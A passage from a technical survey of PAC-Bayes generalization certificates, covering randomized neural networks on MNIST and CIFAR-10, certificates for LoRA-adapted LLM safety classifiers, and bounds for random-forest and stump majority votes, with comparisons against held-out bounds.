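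If λ/n is fixed and the tails of the loss satisfy certain conditions, the resulting excess risk bounds are of order r·ln n/n. With 100,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, replacing r with d/2 would give about 46, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. A bound based on r can still be informative if most directions are flat. Wang and Yang apply the method to filling in missing entries of low-rank matrices and to ReLU networks, and report much tighter bounds than those from classical complexity measures.

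Their results are upper bounds, and r depends on the true risk function, so this method also requires knowledge about the source. The bounds can also be loose. For the perceptron, for example, risk is proportional to the angle from the teacher, so the fraction of the sphere with risk below ε is of order ε^(d−1), and r is d − 1. A bound of order r·ln n/n is therefore larger than the exact error of 0.625·d/n by a logarithmic factor.

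## Certificates computed for neural networks

The true risk function of a real task is unknown, so a certificate for a trained network must be computed from data. For a long time, these certificates were too loose to be useful. Alquier calculates an early type of PAC-Bayes bound for a network with 100 units and finds it vacuous even with a million examples. Researchers obtained useful certificates once they began training randomized networks using the bound itself as the training objective.

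### The procedure

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, describe the procedure in detail. The posterior gives each weight w_j an independent Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. The prior has the same form, with means m_j and a common standard deviation s. The divergence is then a sum over the weights:

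KL(ρ‖π) = Σ_j [ ln(s/σ_j) + ( (μ_j − m_j)² + σ_j² )/(2s²) − 1/2 ].

A weight that keeps the prior's mean and noise adds nothing to this sum.

Training starts with the posterior equal to the prior. At each step the algorithm draws a standard normal number v_j for every weight, sets w_j = μ_j + σ_j·v_j, evaluates the bound on a batch of examples with these weights, and adjusts all the μ_j and σ_j by gradient descent. The 0-1 loss is unsuitable for gradient descent because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction and so leaves the loss the same. Training therefore uses the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues cap this loss because the theorem requires a bounded loss.

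The certificate for the 0-1 loss comes after training. The empirical Gibbs risk is an average over infinitely many networks, so the learner estimates it by drawing m networks from ρ and averaging their training errors. If L̂_m is this average, then with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

kl( L̂_m ‖ E_ρ[L̂(h)] ) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/m.

Inverting kl gives an upper bound on the empirical Gibbs risk. The learner puts this bound into the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem and inverts kl again. The final bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

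Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use δ = 0.025, δ′ = 0.01 and 150,000 sampled networks. If the sampled networks err on 9% of the examples, the Monte Carlo step adds about a quarter of a percentage point. With 1,000 networks, it would add about three points.

One of the networks classifies images from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. It is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 600 units and about 838,000 weights. After training, the empirical Gibbs risk is 0.095 and the divergence divided by n is 0.138, which gives a certificate of 0.316. Guessing at random among the ten digits has a risk of 0.9, so the certificate is far from vacuous. The divergence is about 8,300, or 0.01 per weight, so most weights must have stayed very close to the prior.

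Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also compare values of the prior's standard deviation and the optimizer's settings, and choose the ones that give the best certificate. Strictly, this requires a union bound over all the combinations tried, which adds less than 0.0006 to the right side of the theorem even for 42 million combinations and 30,000 examples.

### From 2001 to 2020

Langford and Caruana introduced the Monte Carlo step and the inversion of kl in 2001, and fitted the noise to an already trained network. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy trained the means and the noise together, by gradient descent on a relaxed form of the bound. Their certificates were non-vacuous for networks with many more weights than training examples, though Alquier calls them "not really tight yet". He credits Dziugaite and Roy with making PAC-Bayes theory more popular than ever.

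A year later Dziugaite and Roy tried Gibbs posteriors on MNIST with the network described above. With λ = 3,000, the randomized rule had a test error of 12% and a certificate of 21%. With λ = 100,000, the test error fell to 6%, but the certificate rose to 65%. They centred the prior using the same data they used to compute the bound, and added a correction based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the result. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the sampling algorithm was known to satisfy the privacy condition only in the limit of infinite running time.

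For the same architecture, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a test error of 2.0% with a certificate of 0.028. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the image, reached a test error of 1.0% with a certificate of 0.0155. Most of the improvement came from a better prior.

### Priors learned from part of the sample

The prior may depend on examples that are not used to compute the bound, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the training set. They train an ordinary network on one part and centre the prior on its weights. They then train the posterior on the whole training set and compute the certificate on the part that the prior did not use. The posterior may use every example because the bound holds for all posteriors at once.

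Training the prior on half of the MNIST data lowers the certificate of the fully connected network from 0.316 to 0.028. The convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had 9 to 15 layers and up to 13 million weights. With 70% of the data used to train the prior, the lowest certificate was 0.167, for a randomized classifier with a test error of 0.148.

García-Pérez and colleagues argue that on a task as hard as CIFAR-10, training the prior on part of the data amounts to a train-test split with added complexity, because the posterior hardly moves from the prior and gains no accuracy. The measurements largely support this. For the 15-layer network with the lowest certificate, the divergence divided by n was 0.0003, and the test error went from 14.9% at the prior's centre to 14.8% for the randomized rule. Posteriors that moved further did improve accuracy. In a 9-layer network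 with half of the data used for the prior, one training objective lowered the error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But its certificate was 0.373, worse than the 0.290 from an objective that barely moved the posterior.

If the posterior hardly moves from the prior, the learner can compute a simpler certificate by testing the network at the prior's centre on the second part of the data and applying the kl bound for a single fixed hypothesis. The comparison below assumes that this network has the same error on the second part as on the test set, and allows the same total failure probability of 0.035.

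| Network | Share of data for the prior | Test error of the prior's centre | Held-out bound for the centre | Lowest PAC-Bayes certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 21.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 70% | 15.9% | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 14.9% | 15.7% | 16.7% |

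The held-out bound is lower every time, and it applies to a deterministic network. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using the published results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. A test bound was lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate in 13 of 14 cases.

### Certificates from data-free priors

García-Pérez and colleagues therefore use only priors that do not depend on the data. They draw the prior's means at random, like the starting weights of an ordinary network, and try standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08. Like Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, they set δ = 0.025 and sample 150,000 networks. On MNIST they train the fully connected architecture with three objectives: the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound, their own RTS bound and the exact kl inverse.

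| Training objective | Certificate | Empirical Gibbs risk | Test error, randomized rule | Test error, mean weights | Test error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.301 | 29.2% | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| RTS | 0.335 | 0.174 | 16.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| Exact inverse | 0.356 | 0.207 | 19.7% | 11.0% | 10.3% |

The exact inverse performs worse than RTS, even though RTS only approximates it. The objectives in this experiment use the cross-entropy loss, while the certificate concerns the 0-1 loss, which is several times larger. Minimising the exact bound for the cross-entropy therefore puts too much weight on the divergence. RTS happens to put less weight on it, which partly corrects the error.

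García-Pérez and colleagues then corrected the balance between loss and divergence directly. During training, the 0-1 loss is roughly proportional to the cross-entropy, so they estimated the ratio from running averages and used the rescaled cross-entropy in the objective. This gave certificates of 0.325 for the exact inverse, 0.329 for RTS and 0.345 for the quadratic bound. When they also tuned a coefficient on the divergence, all three objectives reached 0.315, so the choice of formula matters little once the balance is right. This practically matches the 0.316 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had published for the same architecture with the quadratic objective. On MNIST, then, the new methods make a good certificate easier to reach but do not improve on the best earlier one.

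CIFAR-10 is harder. The table shows the certificates for small convolutional networks trained with the corrected objectives, averaged over ten runs, plus or minus two standard deviations.

| Network | Quadratic | RTS | Exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 9,946 parameters | 0.841 ± 0.101 | 0.745 ± 0.011 | 0.738 ± 0.007 |
| 4 layers, 315,722 parameters | 0.823 ± 0.023 | 0.773 ± 0.007 | 0.758 ± 0.005 |
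| 5 layers, 12,266 parameters | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 ± 0.006 |

Random guessing has a risk of 0.9 here too, so the best of these certificates are non-vacuous but only just useful. With larger networks, training drove the divergence to zero, so the posterior stayed the same as the prior and learned nothing. García-Pérez and colleagues do not report CIFAR-10 test errors for the randomized rule, the mean weights or the ensemble.

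Their 2025 preprint described these as the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, although Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained much lower bounds using learned priors. The conference version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (2026), limits the claim to bounds that are not data-dependent. Even this claim may be too broad. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight certificates for deep networks in 2022 using a data-independent prior that favours compressible networks.

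Ordinary training of the fully connected network on MNIST gives a test error of 1.5%. With the 10,000 test images as held-out data and δ = 0.025, the kl bound for a single hypothesis gives an upper bound of about 1.9% on the network's error rate. The best certificate from a data-free prior is 31.5%, for a randomized classifier that is also much less accurate than this network.

### What randomizing costs in accuracy

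Both groups compare the randomized rule with two other predictors from the same posterior. The mean-weight network sets each weight to its mean μ_j, without noise. The ensemble takes a majority vote among sampled networks, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use 100 of them. The results below are from their experiments and use the quadratic objective, except for the last row, which uses the λ objective.

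| Network | Prior | Certificate | Randomized rule | Mean weights | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random | 0.316 | 9.21% | 5.58% | 5.72% |
| MNIST, convolutional | random | 0.217 | 5.13% | 2.57% | 2.61% |
| MNIST, fully connected | learned, 50% | 0.028 | 2.02% | 1.86% | 1.89% |
| MNIST, convolutional | learned, 50% | 0.016 | 1.04% | 1.05% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learned, 70% | 0.181 | 14.63% | 14.69% | 14.49% |
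| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | learned, 50% | 0.373 | 23.07% | 22.25% | 21.33% |

Across all the MNIST results with random priors in both papers, the randomized rule errs between 1.3 and 2.1 times as often as the mean-weight network. The posterior needs a lot of noise to keep the divergence low, and this noise causes many of the mistakes. Removing the noise, or averaging it out by a vote, eliminates roughly a quarter to a half of the randomized rule's errors.

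With learned priors, the difference is usually too small to matter. On 10,000 test images, an error rate near 14.6% has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so the three results for the 15-layer network are practically equal. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that noise does little harm because training has found a large region of similarly good networks. Another possible explanation is that the prior has little noise. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that a tight certificate needs a small prior variance, which keeps the posterior almost identical to the prior. The 9-layer network in the last row moved further from its prior than the other CIFAR-10 network in the table, and its ensemble beats its randomized rule by 1.7 points.

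The mean-weight network and the ensemble differ little in most rows, as in the perceptron model. Draws from a Bayesian posterior with a correct prior would err, on average, at most twice as often as their vote. The MNIST networks that García-Pérez and colleagues trained with the quadratic objective exceed this limit, with an error rate of 29.2% for the sampled networks and 13.3% for their vote, a ratio of 2.2. The sampled networks therefore disagree with one another more than expected from the accuracy of their vote.

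A learner can also accept a looser certificate in exchange for better accuracy. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the convolutional MNIST network with a random prior and gave the divergence less weight, the randomized rule's error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but the certificate rose from 0.217 to 0.282.

The certificate covers only the randomized rule, which is often the least accurate of the three. Still, in more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, lower certificates went with lower test errors, clearly for the randomized rule and less clearly for the mean-weight network. A guarantee for the mean-weight network needs a further argument, such as smoothness of the loss. Doubling the certificate bounds the error of the ensemble's vote, but in the first row of the table this bound is 63%, while the ensemble's test error is 5.7%.

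In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) leave the network unchanged and train a second model, the surrogate, for which a tight guarantee exists. They bound the difference between the two models' risks by how often the models disagree on unlabelled data. The surrogate can come from PAC-Bayes theory, model compression, or sample compression, in which a few training examples determine the whole predictor. The experiments cover a convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the language models DistilBERT and GPT2 on product reviews. As with every disagreement bound, the result is good only if the surrogate closely imitates the network.

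### What the prior must already contain

Picard-Weibel and colleagues explain why random priors do so badly. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest value that any posterior can reach depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. Redistributing a posterior's probability among hypotheses with equal training error, in proportion to their prior probability, leaves the empirical Gibbs risk unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. The best posterior therefore distinguishes hypotheses by training error alone, and the number of weights and the architecture matter only through the prior's distribution of training errors.

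A prior with a lower average training error can still give a looser certificate, because the certificate depends on how much weight the prior gives to very good hypotheses. Suppose there are 500 examples and the prior is split evenly between a perfect classifier and one that errs half the time. The prior's average error is 0.25, yet a simple form of Catoni's bound gives the Gibbs posterior a certificate of 0.062. A prior concentrated on a single classifier with an error of 0.1 has a lower average error, but the same bound gives a certificate of 0.155.

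For the same form of Catoni's bound, Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that a certificate of 1.5%, with 60,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.035, requires a prior that puts at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its weight on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. Tighter bounds would require less weight. A model that labels each MNIST image at random has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of achieving a training error that low. If the prior sorted the images perfectly into ten groups and only the names of the digits were random, the weight on such predictors would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough, but with 20 perfect groups it would be 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too little.

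Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a certificate from a learned prior detects good generalization without explaining it, since ordinary training on the first part of the data has already produced a network that generalizes. Their theorem also offers an explanation for a puzzling CIFAR-10 result from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who found that the divergence tended to fall as the networks got deeper, although its formula summed more terms. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suspected that individual weights move less in larger networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that deeper networks gave better learned priors, so moving the posterior away from the prior brought less improvement. With random priors the effect should reverse if additional weights make a typical draw from the prior worse, which fits the failure of García-Pérez and colleagues' larger networks.

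### Small samples

Holding out data harms learning more with 30 examples than with 50,000. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, therefore looked for the conditions most favourable to PAC-Bayes. They generated 80,000 artificial classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs and 30 to 60 examples each, and trained neural networks to map a dataset to a prior and a posterior so as to minimise the average certificate. They likewise trained other networks for held-out bounds, and compared all of them on 1,024 new tasks.

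When 40% of each dataset was used for the prior, the best PAC-Bayes certificates were slightly lower than any held-out bound of the kl form, which Foong and colleagues call the Chernoff bound. The exact binomial tail bound, applied to the same held-out errors, was lower still. However, the classifiers trained for the held-out bounds at that split had about twice the true risk of those trained for PAC-Bayes. They were also essentially deterministic, while the PAC-Bayes classifiers stayed random.

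Suppose a fixed classifier makes one mistake on 18 held-out examples, and δ is 0.1. The binomial tail gives the tightest upper bound on its risk, 0.20. The kl bound for a single hypothesis gives 0.24, and the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem with ρ = π gives 0.35. The last is looser than the kl bound because of its ln(2√n) term, which is negligible in large samples but not here.

Foong and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the standard proof can reduce this disadvantage. Whatever convex function replaces kl, the average certificate is at least as large as the one the kl theorem would give without the ln(2√n) term. For ρ = π, this limit is the 0.24 from the example, not the 0.20. Nobody knows whether the theorem without the term is valid in general. In their experiments, Catoni's bound with a well-chosen constant came very close to the limit, so a better formula of the same type would have barely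 improved the certificate.

### Point masses for language models

A large pretrained model also makes the Occam bound practical, because a short code can describe a small change to the model. The bound applies directly to a single deterministic classifier. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses this approach for safety classifiers, which decide whether a language model's response to a prompt is safe. The prior gives a hypothesis with a code length of L bits a weight of about 2^−L, so each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence. Encoding the length itself adds a small further amount.

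LoRA, the usual way to adapt a language model with limited compute, freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its layers. The code for such an adaptor still takes 0.8 to 28 million bits. With 300,000 examples, even 0.8 million bits add about 1.8 to the right side of the theorem, and every certificate for standard LoRA was vacuous.

Lamb and colleagues' own variant, LoRA-GT, trains only one, two or four numbers per layer, rounds them to a few bits each, and stores a single scale for the whole model. For a model with 32 layers, the smallest version uses 64 bits for the rounded numbers and 16 for the scale. A separate scale for every layer would raise the total from 80 bits to 576. With 792 examples and a training error of 15%, that increase alone would raise the certificate from about 0.34 to about 0.65.

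The experiments covered five models from the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Each range below covers all five models, for the 0-1 loss and a failure probability of 0.05.

| Dataset | Training examples | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | Standard LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
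| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's certificates are within about two points of its test errors, while standard LoRA's certificates are 1.000. LoRA-GT raises test error there by 2.1 to 6.7 points, mostly because it trains so few numbers; the rounding adds little. The increase is often larger on the smaller datasets. LoRA-GT also had the lowest certificates for the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

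Lamb and colleagues found that the certificate depends more on the length of the code than on the size of the underlying model. The best code length depends on the sample size. Rounding to 2 bits gave the lowest average certificates on the two small datasets. On the two large ones, 4 bits did better because the extra mistakes from rounding to 2 bits outweighed the benefit of a shorter code.

They argue that such certificates, unlike held-out bounds, show how the simplicity of an adaptation relates to generalization. But standard LoRA has the highest certificate and the lower test error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the certificates rank the adaptors in the wrong order. The code length determines how strong a bound the theorem can prove, but here it poorly predicts which classifier makes fewer mistakes.

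Held-out bounds also compare well with PAC-Bayes certificates here. Lamb and colleagues varied the share of data held out from 0.1% to 50%. When the share was very small, the PAC-Bayes certificates were lower, by up to 0.27 on Egida. The held-out bounds became lower at about 10% on the two small datasets and about 1% on Aegis, and on BeaverTails the two never differed by more than 0.03. Ten percent of Egida is only 79 examples. If a standard LoRA classifier made 8 mistakes on them, the kl bound would certify a risk of about 0.20, well below the 0.36 of the best LoRA-GT certificate. This assumes that training on the remaining 90% would not reduce accuracy much.

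The certificate also requires the pretrained model to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, so it would fail if pretraining had included them. Like a held-out bound, it holds only while the monitored language model, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same.

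## Experiments with voting ensembles

A forest has a finite number of voters, so researchers can measure every quantity in the bounds on the vote: the Gibbs risk, the tandem loss and the disagreement. The important results in each experiment are how far the certificate lies above the vote's test error and whether choosing the weights by minimising the bound improves or worsens the vote.

### Certifying a forest without losing training data

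A random forest trains each tree on n examples drawn with replacement from a training set of size n, so each tree misses about 37% of the training set. These are the tree's out-of-bag examples, and its error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its risk. Every example therefore helps to train some trees and test others. Masegosa and colleagues use the weighted average of these error rates as the empirical Gibbs risk and replace n in the theorem with the size of the smallest out-of-bag set. The proof still works because it bounds the exponential moment of each hypothesis separately, and each tree is independent of its own out-of-bag examples.

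Estimating the tandem loss requires examples that neither tree in a pair was trained on, which make up only about 13% of the data. With 56,000 training images from MNIST, the smallest out-of-bag set contained about 20,400 images, and the smallest overlap between two such sets contained about 7,300.

Cross-bounding is another way to use all the data. Leblanc and Germain split the training set into halves, train half of the trees on each, and test each group on the other half. A theorem by Zantedeschi and colleagues (2021) combines the two results into a bound on the weighted average of the two groups' risks. All the examples contribute to the bound, but each tree trains on only half. Decision stumps, which compare a single feature with a threshold, need neither scheme if the thresholds do not depend on the data.

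### Certificates for ordinary forests

Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin computed several generalisation bounds for standard random forests in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*. Masegosa and colleagues report that the first-order bound, which is twice the Gibbs risk, was typically tighter than the various forms of the C-bound.

Masegosa and colleagues tested forests on 17 datasets of roughly 3,000 to 70,000 examples each. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing, trained forests of 100 fully grown, equally weighted trees, and repeated the procedure 50 times. The first-order bound was lower than every form of the C-bound on six of the seven two-label datasets. The table gives results for seven of the 17 datasets and uses the trees' average out-of-bag error as the error of the randomized rule.

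| Dataset | Error of the randomized rule | Error of the vote | First-order certificate | Tandem certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.9% | 16.9% | 45.2% | 57.9% |
| Cod-RNA | 8.5% | 4.0% | 18.7% | 17.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.5% | 11.8% | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | 18.7% | 3.1% | 39.6% | 35.9% |
| Protein | 53.9% | 33.0% | above 100% | above 100% |
| Sensorless | 2.2% | 0.13% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
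| Splice | 17.6% | 3.0% | 45.4% | 43.7% |

On MNIST, the first-order certificate is more than 12 times the vote's error, but little of this gap comes from estimation. With equal weights and a uniform prior, the divergence is zero, and the certificate for the randomized rule is 19.8%, about a point above its measured error of 18.7%. The rest of the gap arises because the first-order bound doubles the randomized rule's risk, and that rule errs six times as often as the vote. More data would hardly help, since twice the measured error is still 37%.

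A lack of data weakens the tandem bound more. On the out-of-bag examples, four times the tandem loss is lower than twice the Gibbs risk on 12 of the 17 datasets, but the tandem certificate is lower on only five. On Splice, a set of DNA sequences, the two measured values are 0.20 and 0.35, but the smallest overlap contains only 293 examples, and the certificates are almost equal.

Smaller training samples give larger overlaps. When Masegosa and colleagues trained each tree on n/2 draws instead of n, the smallest overlap on Splice tripled and the tandem certificate fell from 43.7% to 35.8%, but the vote's error rose from 3.0% to 3.4%. On MNIST, where the overlaps were already large, the certificate rose to 38.3% because the individual trees got worse.

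Wu and colleagues' parametric form of the second-order bound can improve on the tandem bound. With the best μ, it equals the C-bound, which at the measured values lowers the result from 0.20 to 0.15 for Splice but only from 0.307 to 0.299 for MNIST. Even if the Gibbs risk and the tandem loss were known exactly, the MNIST certificate would therefore still be almost ten times the vote's error.

Masegosa and colleagues also tested the form of the tandem bound that uses disagreement on unlabelled inputs. On the larger two-label datasets, they kept the labels for 5% to 50% of the training data. The disagreement form's advantage was greatest when labels were scarcest, and in most cases the tandem form overtook it as the share of labels grew. At 5%, there were 19 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one, far fewer than their rule of thumb, the square of the number of labelled examples. The rule therefore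 seems too strict for forests, where the out-of-bag overlaps leave few labelled examples for the tandem loss.

### How much better the vote is

The vote had a lower error than the randomized rule on all 17 datasets. The randomized rule erred 1.2 times as often as the vote on Adult, a census dataset about incomes, and 17 times as often on Sensorless, a dataset about the condition of electric motors. The median ratio was 2.1. The vote made no test errors on Mushroom.

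On nine datasets the ratio is above 2, the limit under a correct prior, so the trees do not behave like draws from a well-specified Bayesian posterior. They resemble draws from an underconfident posterior, since two trees disagree more often than a single tree errs on 14 of the 17 datasets.

The ratio of disagreement to error also predicts how much voting helps.

| Disagreement divided by error of one tree | Datasets | Reduction in error from voting |
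|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 3 | 19–40% |
| 1.09 to 1.22 | 6 | 39–52% |
| Above 1.4 | 8 | 76–100% |

Under the tandem bound, the vote's risk is at most four times the tandem loss. In these forests, the vote's test error was at most 1.4 times the measured tandem loss, and on MNIST it was 0.4 times. This fits Theisen and colleagues' finding that real ensembles are nearly always competent, a property that limits the factor to two.

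### What minimising the bound does to the vote

Masegosa and colleagues then chose the trees' weights by minimising each bound. Both bounds fell, but the effects on the vote's test error were very different.

| Dataset | Equal weights | First-order bound minimised | Tandem bound minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.9% | 19.1% | 17.0% |
| Cod-RNA | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Letter | 3.6% | 15.0% | 3.8% |
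| MNIST | 3.1% | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| Protein | 33.0% | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| Sensorless | 0.13% | 1.30% | 0.12% |

Minimising the first-order bound raised the average test error on every dataset except Mushroom, where it stayed at zero. The minimisation placed nearly all the weight on a few trees, and on MNIST the resulting vote was hardly better than an average tree.

The divergence term is too weak to prevent all the weight from going to one tree. With 100 trees and a uniform prior, that gives a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6, which on 20,400 out-of-bag images raises the bound on the randomized rule's error by only about 0.3 percentage points. Any tree whose out-of-bag error is more than 0.3 points below the average therefore gives a smaller bound by itself than the whole forest does. The standard error of each tree's estimate is also about 0.3 points, so a few of the 100 trees will fall that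 far below the average by luck.

Minimising the tandem bound keeps the weight spread over many trees, because two copies of the same tree always err together. Compared with equal weights, it improves the certificate but barely changes the accuracy. The average test error never rose by more than half a percentage point or fell by as much as a tenth of a point.

### Randomizing over whole votes

Zantedeschi and colleagues avoid oracle bounds by using a randomized rule that, for each input, draws a complete vector of voting weights from a Dirichlet distribution and takes the corresponding majority vote. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem applies directly, with weight vectors as the hypotheses.

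With two labels, the error has an exact formula. The total weight of the voters that are wrong on a given input follows a beta distribution, and the rule errs when this weight is at least one half. Suppose the Dirichlet parameters sum to 20 and the wrong voters account for 30% of that sum. A rule that draws a single voter errs 30% of the time on this input, but a rule that draws weights for all the voters errs only 3.2% of the time. If the parameters sum to 200, the second rule practically never errs. However, a more concentrated distribution usually lies further from the prior.

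Bastian and colleagues compared this method with older ones on 15 datasets, with ten runs each. They also tested a disintegrated version, which draws one weight vector after training and keeps it. Each cell below lists the certificate, then the test error. The voters are decision stumps with ten thresholds per feature, and the binomial bound uses 100 draws.

| Dataset | First-order | Binomial | Random vote | One vote, drawn once |
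|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 12.3% / 4.6% | 11.4% / 1.1% | 4.7% / 1.3% | 6.0% / 1.9% |
| Phishing | 25.7% / 11.3% | 24.6% / 6.8% | 13.6% / 8.2% | 15.3% / 7.9% |
| Cod-RNA | 49.5% / 23.5% | 36.2% / 12.4% | 15.9% / 12.8% | 18.2% / 14.7% |
| Splice | 54.7% / 22.3% | 46.4% / 7.1% | 32.1% / 14.4% | 29.3% / 10.1% |
| Adult | 46.9% / 22.1% | 41.0% / 16.2% | 24.8% / 22.3% | 26.8% / 24.1% |

Drawing whole votes gives much lower certificates than doubling. On Cod-RNA, the certificate is only three points above the test error. But the vote trained with the binomial bound had a lower average test error than the random vote on eight of the nine two-label datasets. Some of these differences are within the noise. The certificates therefore tend to rank these methods in the wrong order.

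Training on the certificate can also fail. On Adult, the votes drawn once had a test error of 24.07% in all ten runs. The less common label makes up 24.08% of that dataset, so these votes almost certainly predicted the more common label for every example. On Splice, the random vote's test error had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, which suggests that training sometimes got stuck.

For tasks with more than two labels, Bastian and colleagues used forests and cross-bounding. On MNIST, the first-order certificate was 47.2%, the binomial one 30.8%, and the random vote's 15.9%. Fixing the draw raised the random vote's certificate to only 16.0%. On Haberman, a dataset of 306 surgery patients, fixing the draw raised it from 42% to 51%, because the log-ratio and its variation matter more in a small sample. With cross-bounding, the certificate covers the average risk of two votes, one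 for each half of the data, so the guarantee is weaker for someone who deploys only one of them.

### Tight certificates for inaccurate votes

Leblanc and Germain tested their partition bound on seven binary classification datasets with stumps and five larger tasks with forests of 200 trees, using five random seeds. For each bound, they tried every applicable distribution, over either single voters or whole votes, and reported the one with the lowest certificate. The partition bound gave the lowest certificate on all 12 datasets. On Adult it gave 23.2%, compared with 46.9% for the first-order bound, and on MNIST it gave 23.6%, compared with 26.9%.

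A lower certificate often came with lower accuracy. On MNIST, the vote with the 23.6% certificate has a test error of 22.6%, compared with 8.0% for the vote with the 26.9% certificate. The full MNIST results show how much the choice of distribution matters.

| Bound | What the randomized rule draws | Certificate for the vote | Test error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | one tree | 23.6% | 22.6% |
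| First-order | a whole vote (Gaussian) | 26.9% | 8.0% |
| Partition | a whole vote (Dirichlet) | 31.3% | 4.3% |
| Binomial | one tree | 35.8% | 4.3% |
| Tandem | one tree | 44.7% | 4.4% |

The trade-off arises because the partition bound's factor is almost 2 for many voters of similar weight but only 1 when a single voter has all the weight. Leblanc and Germain train by minimising the bound on the Gibbs risk, which pushes the weights towards a single voter, as it did in Masegosa and colleagues' forests. The certificate is then tight because there is no longer a gap between the vote and its voters to allow for, but the vote has also lost its advantage over them. An error of 22.6% is about what one would expect from a single tree, since the trees that Masegosa and colleagues trained on half-size samples of MNIST misclassified 20.6% of the images.

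The same pattern is clearer on three of the stump datasets, Haberman, Mushroom and SVMguide1, where the partition certificate is half the first-order certificate and the test errors are identical. This would happen if both methods had put practically all the weight on the same stump. The partition bound would then give the stump's own certificate, while the first-order bound would needlessly double it.

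Leblanc and Germain adjusted the weights after training, which lowered some certificates but hardly changed the test errors. The loss of accuracy must therefore come mainly from the training objective.

The trade-off does not appear on every dataset. On Sensorless, the Dirichlet version of the partition bound gave both the lowest certificate, 1.4%, and the lowest test error, 0.4%. It also gave the lowest of both on Pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, at 8.9% and 1.4%. Both tasks are easy for a forest, so a vote can be accurate by a wide margin while staying close to the prior.

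The halved certificate on Adult is only slightly lower than the one for a trivial rule. Always predicting the more common label gives an error of 24.1%, and with about 26,000 examples the kl bound for a single fixed hypothesis would certify this rule at 24.7%. The partition bound is 1.5 points lower, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds. The vote trained with the tandem bound has a test error of 15.8%, but its certificate is 52.9%.

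Together with Bastian and colleagues' results, the Dirichlet certificates also show where the factor of two remains. On MNIST, the certificate is 15.9% for a randomly drawn vote, 16.0% for one vote drawn once and then fixed, and 31.3% for the vote that uses the average weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures are 22.6%, 22.6% and 44.8%. The forests differ somewhat between the two papers, but the pattern matches the theory, which predicts that in a large sample fixing a random draw raises the certificate only slightly, while using the average weights almost doubles it.

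A held-out bound is far lower than any of these. If the 14,000 MNIST images that Masegosa and colleagues set aside are used as held-out data, the kl bound for a single hypothesis gives an upper bound of 3.5% on the error of their equally weighted forest. Holding out that many images leaves 20% less data for training, a loss that out-of-bag bounds avoid.

### Limits of tabular and small-image data

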